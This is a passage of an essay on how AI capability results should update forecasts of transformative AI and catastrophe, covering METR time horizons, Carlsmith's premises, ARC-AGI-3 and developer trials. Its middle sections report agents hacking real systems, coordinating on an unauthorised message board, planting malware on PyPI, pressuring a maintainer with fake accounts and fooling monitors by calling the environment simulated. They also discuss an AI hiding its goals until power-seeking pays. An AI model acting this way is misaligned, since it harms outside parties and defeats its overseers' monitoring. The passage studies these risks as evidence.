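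Such shortcuts would have been about as likely whether or not transformative AI was coming by 2040, so the more of the 8% they accounted for, the closer the ratio should have been to 1. Suppose, for example, that gold by shortcut had a 4% chance in either case. Gold by more general methods would then account for only 8.8 percentage points of the 12.8% above and 2.4 of the 6.4%, a ratio of about 3.7.

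The AIs that won gold in 2025 were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. By this reasoning, they were stronger evidence than "an AI won gold" would be alone. Their failure on the sixth problem makes them weaker evidence. Christiano had written that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction." This implies a figure below 40%.

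The size of the update also depends on the year of the result. The commenter who proposed the factor of 1.05 said that he would update more if an AI won gold in 2022 than if it did so in 2025, although both would settle the bet in the same way. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AI reached the silver-medal standard. This did not count under Christiano's terms, but it made gold in 2025 much more likely, so nobody who followed the field should still have put the probability at 8% by the time of the win. The full update from 25% was right for someone who had not followed the field in the intervening years.

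Even so, the bet is a better guide than most reactions to such news, because Christiano committed to the size of his update before he knew the outcome. After the win, one reader of the post said he had lost track of which views had led to the disagreement.

### One study, opposite updates

A single result can also move two reasonable people in opposite directions. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR timed paid experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the tasks to models released since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to how long a task takes a human expert. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. In the original study,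 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish them much faster. The AI's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its results on individual tasks vary widely. When OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

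Forecasters on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about what the study meant for AGI. One view was that it was little help in predicting AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. OpenAI's newest model at the time, o3, had a horizon of about an hour and a half. Reaching a working month from there takes almost seven doublings, or about two years if each takes three and a half months. If it then takes two more years to get from month-long programming tasks to AGI, AGI arrives in 2029, while the boldest forecasters expected it by 2027.

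The reply was that an AI able to do a month of programming would be a large step towards AGI, and that the study suggested this was five years away or less. Anyone who would have lengthened their timelines if the answer had been 20 years should shorten them on hearing five, unless they had expected something even faster. One participant shortened his timelines when he saw an early version with only the recent, faster trend, then reversed most of that change when he saw the longer trend.

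Another forecaster in the discussion said the right update depended on a person's starting estimate. Someone who gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance should lower that estimate a little, someone at 20% to 25% should keep it about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise it.

As with the Riemann proof, the likelihood ratio depends on which alternatives a person has in mind, and that dependence can even reverse the direction of an update. The future could go three ways: AI progress is very fast and AGI arrives by 2027, progress is steady and AGI arrives some years later, or progress soon stalls. Suppose that METR's finding had a 30% chance if progress is very fast, 60% if it is steady and 10% if it is about to stall. These figures and the starting credences in the table are illustrative.

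| | Very fast, before | Steady, before | Stall, before | Likelihood ratio for "very fast" | Very fast, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | 38% |
| Second person | 25% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 25% |
| Third person | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.4 | 14% |

The first person's main alternative to very fast progress was steady progress. The finding was more likely under steady progress, so their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027 fell. The third person's main alternative was a stall, which made the finding less likely, so their estimate rose. Whether the finding raises or lowers someone's estimate therefore depends on what they expected to happen if AGI didn't arrive by 2027. Although the first and third people's estimates moved in opposite directions, the gap between them narrowed from 40 points to 24.

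### A record that lengthened timelines

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared its time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes with the previous record of an hour and 50 minutes. At 80% reliability, the record rose from 20 minutes to 25. A commenter there took this as strong evidence against the faster curve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. That curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year.

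Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also lengthened his timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he forecast the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than transformative AI. He lowered his probability of this happening by the start of 2029 from 25% in January to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change in odds implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, or almost one bit of evidence against the milestone arriving by then, and the second implies a ratio of about 0.82.

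Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the longer-run figure of 210 days. But in January he had thought there were good arguments for much faster progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, and had finished several very large training runs, but none of this had produced a big jump.

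Raising the time horizon at 80% reliability from 25 minutes to a working month takes between eight and nine doublings. He expected each doubling to take 170 days, or four years in total. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He thought it would probably take more than another year after that to automate the engineering side of AI research, and then perhaps three to 18 months to automate the rest. On these estimates, the whole sequence is very unlikely to finish before 2029.

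The forecast for 2033 moved less because the same evidence gave reasons to raise it and to lower it. Steady progress in 2025 made a stall soon after GPT-4 less plausible, which favours automation by 2033. Greenblatt thought the absence of a big jump slightly outweighed this. Someone who had feared an imminent stall could have shortened their timelines based on the same data.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, GPT-5. OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, a modest GPT-5 was fairly likely even if progress was very fast, and the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1. This is a fair objection to an update based on GPT-5 alone, but it is weaker against Greenblatt's update, which drew on eight months of results from several companies.

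### A higher score on a crowded scale

The next large update was in the opposite direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

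The 12-hour figure was a poor guide by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they would take a person. With an interval that wide, a true horizon of 10 hours can hardly be distinguished from one of 30. Cotra relied more on the specific tasks AI had completed. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it very plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

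In a progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more than it used to. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

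Equal jumps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them about two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Treating each doubling as equal evidence would have given too much weight to the early ones.

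The growth rate has held up better than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. So a new model's score is now weak evidence about exactly what that model can do, but the whole series is still fairly good evidence about how fast AI is improving on tasks of this kind.

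In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

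Critics doubt that long horizons on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work at all. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison has weak points, some of which Naam discusses. He had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the companies' horizons look too short.

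If Naam is even partly right, a long horizon on tidy, checkable tasks would be quite probable even in a world where AI is many years from automating research. Readers tend to leave out this probability, and correcting it would make a new record weaker evidence that automation is near. Someone who thinks skill on METR's tasks carries over almost fully would give the same record a much higher likelihood ratio.

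## From a capability to a catastrophe

Time horizons, medals and proofs are evidence about what AI can do. A reader worried about catastrophe usually takes such a result to suggest that AI is becoming generally capable, and then reasons that generally capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Both steps can be sound even if the result is only weak evidence of a catastrophe, or evidence against one.

### Support that doesn't carry over

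Support, unlike entailment, is not always transitive. One claim can support a second, and the second can support a third, without the first supporting the third. *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) gives the example of a card drawn from an ordinary deck. Learning that the card is a heart raises the chance that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the chance that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the chance that it is a diamond to zero.

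The chain breaks because "heart" contains more information than "red". If Smith, a reliable witness, instead looked at the card and reported only that it was red, a diamond would become more likely. The report bears on the suit only through the colour, so it would add nothing for someone who had already seen that the card was red (the colour "screens off" the report from the suit).

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that screening off is enough for support to carry over. Write E for a capability result, M for "AI is becoming generally capable" and H for "advanced AI will cause a catastrophe". The probability of H is an average of its probabilities with and without M:

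P(H) = P(H given M) × P(M) + P(H given not-M) × P(not-M)

If M screens off E from H, then learning E leaves P(H given M) and P(H given not-M) as they were. It changes only the weights, by making M more probable. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

P(H given E) − P(H) = [P(H given M) − P(H given not-M)] × [P(M given E) − P(M)]

The first bracket is positive if M supports H, and the second is positive if E supports M. If both are positive, their product is too, so E supports H. But both brackets are differences between probabilities, so neither can be more than 1, and their product is usually small.

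### The chain formula

The same reasoning gives a likelihood ratio. Four probabilities go into it:

- a = P(E given M)
- b = P(E given not-M)
- p = P(M given H)
- q = P(M given not-H)

In a future with a catastrophe, M is true with probability p, and the result then has probability a. M is false with probability 1 − p, and the result then has probability b. Screening off is what allows the use of the same a and b whether or not there is a catastrophe. So

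P(E given H) = a·p + b·(1 − p)

P(E given not-H) = a·q + b·(1 − q)

and the likelihood ratio of E on H is

[a·p + b·(1 − p)] / [a·q + b·(1 − q)]

Suppose, as an illustration, that a result had a 60% chance if AI is becoming generally capable and a 20% chance if it isn't, so that its ratio on M is 3. Suppose also that general capability has a 90% chance in futures with a catastrophe and a 60% chance in futures without one. The ratio on H is then

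(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance should now give it 12.4%. That is an increase of 2.4 percentage points, while their credence in general capability rises by 21 points, from 63% to 84%.

Better evidence would not raise the ratio on H much. When E supports M and M supports H, that ratio can never exceed p/q, which is the ratio we would get from knowing that M is true. Here p/q is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5.

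| Ratio of the result on general capability | Ratio on catastrophe | New credence in catastrophe, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 1.42 | 13.6% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 14.2% |
| Proof | 1.5 | 14.3% |

Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that this weakening doesn't depend on using the likelihood ratio. They show for 13 measures of support that evidence supports each claim in a chain less than the one before, provided each claim screens off what comes before it and none entails its neighbour. For example, if general capability leads to catastrophe only through a further step, such as companies giving AI agents wide powers, and that step has the same 90% and 60%, the ratio of 3 shrinks to 1.27 and then to 1.07.

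Their theorem doesn't determine how much support is lost, but the loss is extreme in one of their examples. If support is the new probability divided by the old one, E can multiply the probability of M by about 100,000, and M can do the same for H, while E multiplies the probability of H by only about 1.01. This can happen if the probability of M starts at one in a trillion, because multiplying that by 100,000 gives one in ten million, which is still too small to matter. So a capability result can fail to change a person's estimate of catastrophe either because they were already nearly sure of general capability or because they still think it very unlikely.

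The result can also be almost as strong evidence about catastrophe as about general capability. Suppose someone gives general capability a 50% chance, and thinks there is a 90% chance of catastrophe with it and none without it. For this person p is 1 and q is about 9%, so the limit is 11 instead of 1.5. The same result, with its ratio of 3 on general capability, has a ratio of 2.5 on catastrophe and raises their estimate of catastrophe from 45% to 67.5%. Their reasoning from capability to catastrophe is sound. They disagree with the first person about how dangerous generally capable AI would be, which a mathematics result can't settle.

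### Carlsmith's six premises

A single middle claim is a crude picture of how AI might cause a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a more detailed one. It divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

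In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. In the table, each probability assumes all the premises above it are true. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
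| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
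| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives only 0.2%. Each figure is the group's median for that row, and the product of these medians need not equal the group's median for the total.

A capability result bears mainly on the first premise. The Riemann proof is evidence that AI can do outstanding research, and the months of work on one problem are some evidence of planning, though Alpöge directed much of that work. The proof is hardly evidence of strategic awareness. A capability result also bears on the second premise if it shows that agents are useful. The third premise is about how hard it is to give AI the right objectives, or to keep it in circumstances where the wrong ones do no harm. The fourth and fifth depend heavily on whether companies and governments respond to early failures. The sixth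 is largely a question of values. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims about capabilities, misaligned goals and power-seeking.

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to 5.1%. He gives the first premise 65%, so evidence for that premise alone could raise the total to at most 5.1 / 0.65, or 7.9%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 on that premise would raise it from 65% to 85%, and the total to 6.7%. For the superforecasters, even proof of the first premise would raise the total only from 1% to 1.25%. They were already surer than Carlsmith of the first three premises. Their total is lower because of the last three, on which a theorem has little bearing.

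In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Even certainty about the first premise would not have raised his original estimate that far, so he had presumably also become more worried about some of the other premises.

These calculations may understate how correlated the premises are because, as Carlsmith warns, people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises were true. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the overall probability. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

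A capability result could affect several premises at once, for example by changing estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Carlsmith argues that if AI improves very quickly, people have less time to learn from failures and correct them, which makes the fourth and fifth premises more likely. A sudden jump in ability is evidence of such rapid progress, so it could change the estimated risk of catastrophe even for someone who already knew that APS systems would be possible by 2070.

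### Results that also reveal behaviour

Screening off fails more obviously when a result shows how an AI behaves. In an example Roche takes from Shogenji, the fact that the Dalai Lama lives in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi. If somebody else reports that he lives there, the report is evidence that he speaks Hindi only because it is evidence that he lives in India. If he says so himself, in Hindi, his statement is direct evidence that he speaks the language, even to someone who already knew where he lives. Roche proves that the evidence still supports the final hypothesis in such cases, provided that the extra information never counts against it. But as Roche and Shogenji point out, the support need no longer weaken from one step to the next, so p/q is no longer a limit.

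AI agents provided evidence of this kind in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

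Breaking into a real company's systems is a striking capability result, but it also shows what the agents would do with the ability. METR (2026) treats ability and its use as separate questions in its June progress report, which rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. The Decoder reports that METR then urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

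Each kind of evidence has its own likelihood ratio, and the two can be multiplied if the second is conditional on the first. In the earlier illustration, evidence of ability had a ratio of 1.27 for catastrophe. If the behaviour was also twice as likely in futures with a catastrophe as in those without one, the combined ratio is 2.5, which raises an estimate of 10% to 22%, compared with at most 14.3% from proof of general capability alone.

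Whether the behaviour deserves a ratio of 2 depends on why the agents did it. In the most worrying of Anthropic's incidents, testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

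In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation. If it believed that, the incident shows great ability and a serious mistake about its surroundings, but perhaps no willingness to do harm. Anthropic took roughly this view in July and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The incident had become stronger evidence of danger, even though the model's ability had not changed.

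The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in tests with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even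 when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

These incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise. He gave it only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. But Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The premise is about seeking power, though, and the evidence for that is weaker. Anthropic found that its models stuck to their assigned exercises, never worked with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. The OpenAI agents did work together, which makes their case harder to dismiss as one model's narrow pursuit of a task.

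The incidents' effect on the fourth and fifth premises is less clear. Carlsmith expected "a good number of warning shots" whether or not people respond well enough to avoid a disaster. If he is right, a warning shot's likelihood ratio for catastrophe is closer to 1 than it first seems. How people respond may be better evidence. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. In a replication of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models attacked only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

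### When a capability result lowers the estimate

Good behaviour can weaken a capability result as evidence of risk. Snider's argument about the Riemann proof relies on this, citing the absence of any reported misbehaviour by Claude. Suppose that visible misbehaviour during such a project has a 20% chance in futures with a catastrophe and a 10% chance in futures without one. Misbehaviour would then have a ratio of 2, as before, and its absence a ratio of 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89. Multiplying that by the 1.27 for ability gives 1.13, which still raises an estimate of 10% to 11.2%. The proof would lower the estimate only if the good behaviour had a ratio below 0.79.

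Good behaviour after deployment may be weak evidence that an AI is safe. Carlsmith argues that an AI with long-term goals of its own might behave well for a long time, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of people noticing and correcting it. A dangerous system would then be nearly as likely to behave well as a safe one. Good behaviour could be stronger evidence if dangerous AI usually misbehaved early and visibly.

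How an AI achieves a result also affects how much the result should change the risk estimate. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting his second premise is that collections of specialised systems, which don't plan or understand power, might do most useful work. Suppose such a collection made a great scientific discovery, which raised his first premise from 65% to 70% but lowered his second from 80% to 70%. His total would fall from 5.1% to 4.8%. As with the heart and the diamond, the discovery would be evidence that AI is becoming highly capable, but it would also make the kind of AI his argument is about less likely.

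Some abilities also make AI easier to control. Carlsmith notes that future technology, including AI, could improve the monitoring of AI systems. After its first disclosures, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. People could not have read that many transcripts in a reasonable time, so this capability result should reassure a worried reader a little. But Anthropic also tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded them, too, that the environment was simulated.

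## Whether the result shows what it is said to show

Most people who update on a capability result see only a company's announcement, a news story or a point on a chart, any of which can mislead them about what the AI did. Such an account is therefore one more link between the evidence and the hypothesis, and the chain formula from the previous section gives its effect.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a result had a 30% chance if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 (H) and a 10% chance if it won't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the result is real, a report of it appears 95% of the time. If it isn't real, a report appears anyway 20% of the time. Then

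P(report given H) = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 42.5%

P(report given not-H) = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 27.5%

and the ratio is only about 1.5. Someone who started at 20% should move to 28%, whereas the result itself would have justified 43%.

Nearly all of this loss comes from the false reports. If a report followed every real result, the ratio would rise only to 1.6, but cutting the rate of false reports from 20% to 1% would raise it to 2.8. The loss is greatest for surprising results. A result with a 3% chance if H is true and a 1% chance if it is false also has a ratio of 3. But with the same 20% rate of false reports, the report has a ratio of just 1.07, because most reports of something so unlikely would be false. That is why the Lean checks on the Riemann proof mattered so much. Few people expected the proof, and without the checks a sensible reader would have thought it was probably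 wrong.

A report can be false in this sense even if every number in it is correct, because the AI may have achieved the score without having the ability that readers infer from it.

### Remembered answers

An AI may have seen a test's questions during training and be repeating answers it couldn't have worked out, a problem researchers call contamination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND mostly drafted by language models and then revised by staff, says that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. Developers also tune their models towards well-known benchmarks, and the best models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years.

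Contamination can be a matter of degree. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server in a popular programming language. The training data probably contained many similar programs, so the AI had an advantage that it wouldn't have on most software work.

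A contaminated test gives high scores whether or not the AI has the skill, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. The RAND report recommends keeping some questions secret and regularly writing new ones. Unsolved problems are safer still, because there is no existing solution for the AI to have memorised, as was the case when an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

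ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that the most advanced models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it did so only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

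The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September about the previous version of the model, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapter for OpenAI's models also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter, and the better run also cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, so the setup made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

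OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on simple puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and compress its history. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

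OpenAI has a point, because the adapter doesn't give the model any answers, and nobody asks human players to forget their reasoning after every move. The 100% score is more informative about what OpenAI's models can do when set up well. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, since an adapter built for one company's models may help them more than a rival's. The choice of setup matters less for judging how fast AI is improving. Frontier models went from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months, and only the last 30 points depend on the setup.

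The test may not measure what its name suggests. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra came close to the efficiency part on these games, since on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. But games cover only some of the skills a human can acquire. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the September result impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI". He expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and thought the key unknown was how robust its abilities were.

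Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since tested something closer to this by giving six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. One employer's standard is also a narrow test, and possibly a demanding one. Still, a model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fell short at an office job, so the score can't be strong evidence that a model is ready for one.

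### From benchmarks to ordinary work

The best-known attempt to measure this gap is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, when AI was already scoring well on programming benchmarks. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Defining the tasks first mattered because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces, and both look like extra output.

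The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, and that AI could score high on benchmarks without improving at least one important kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about AI's usefulness elsewhere, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and those projects had very high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues wrote that the results did not imply that AI was useless in other realistic settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up developers in this one. The trial is also weak evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035,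 because clumsy tools in early 2025 were likely whether or not it does.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer AI, and the results were harder to interpret. In a February update, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
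| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. But many developers now disliked working without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup and only very weak evidence of how large it is.

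Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the earlier one. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

A third method is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot supports the claim that newer models help more on a task with a measurable goal. It can't show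 how much faster people work with AI than without it, because everyone had AI.

Even a real speedup in one activity may not carry over fully to the final product. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half reviewing and testing it. AI then makes the writing three times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged. Each release now takes two-thirds as long, so the team can release only 50% more software in the same time. Anyone who judged by writing speed would greatly overestimate AI's effect on finished software, but citing only the gap between writing speed and output would leave out the 50% gain.

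Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, worked through a real case of this kind at Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a standard economic model, if researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output grows by a factor M while everything else stays the same, their total output grows by

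M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. AI may also write longer code than the job needs. If the code is 1.83 times as long as necessary, a rough figure from METR's first trial, M falls to 4.4, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Research also depends on computing power, so research as a whole speeds up by less. Under a formula Kwa takes from Greenblatt, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. "Eight times as much code" is thus compatible with AI research less than doubling in speed, although Kwa finds even that rather alarming.

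### Which results reach the reader

Which results people hear about depends on what companies choose to announce and what readers choose to pass on. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Readers then spread a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard setup, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a remarkable rise. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. Marcus says that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got to try the model before its release.

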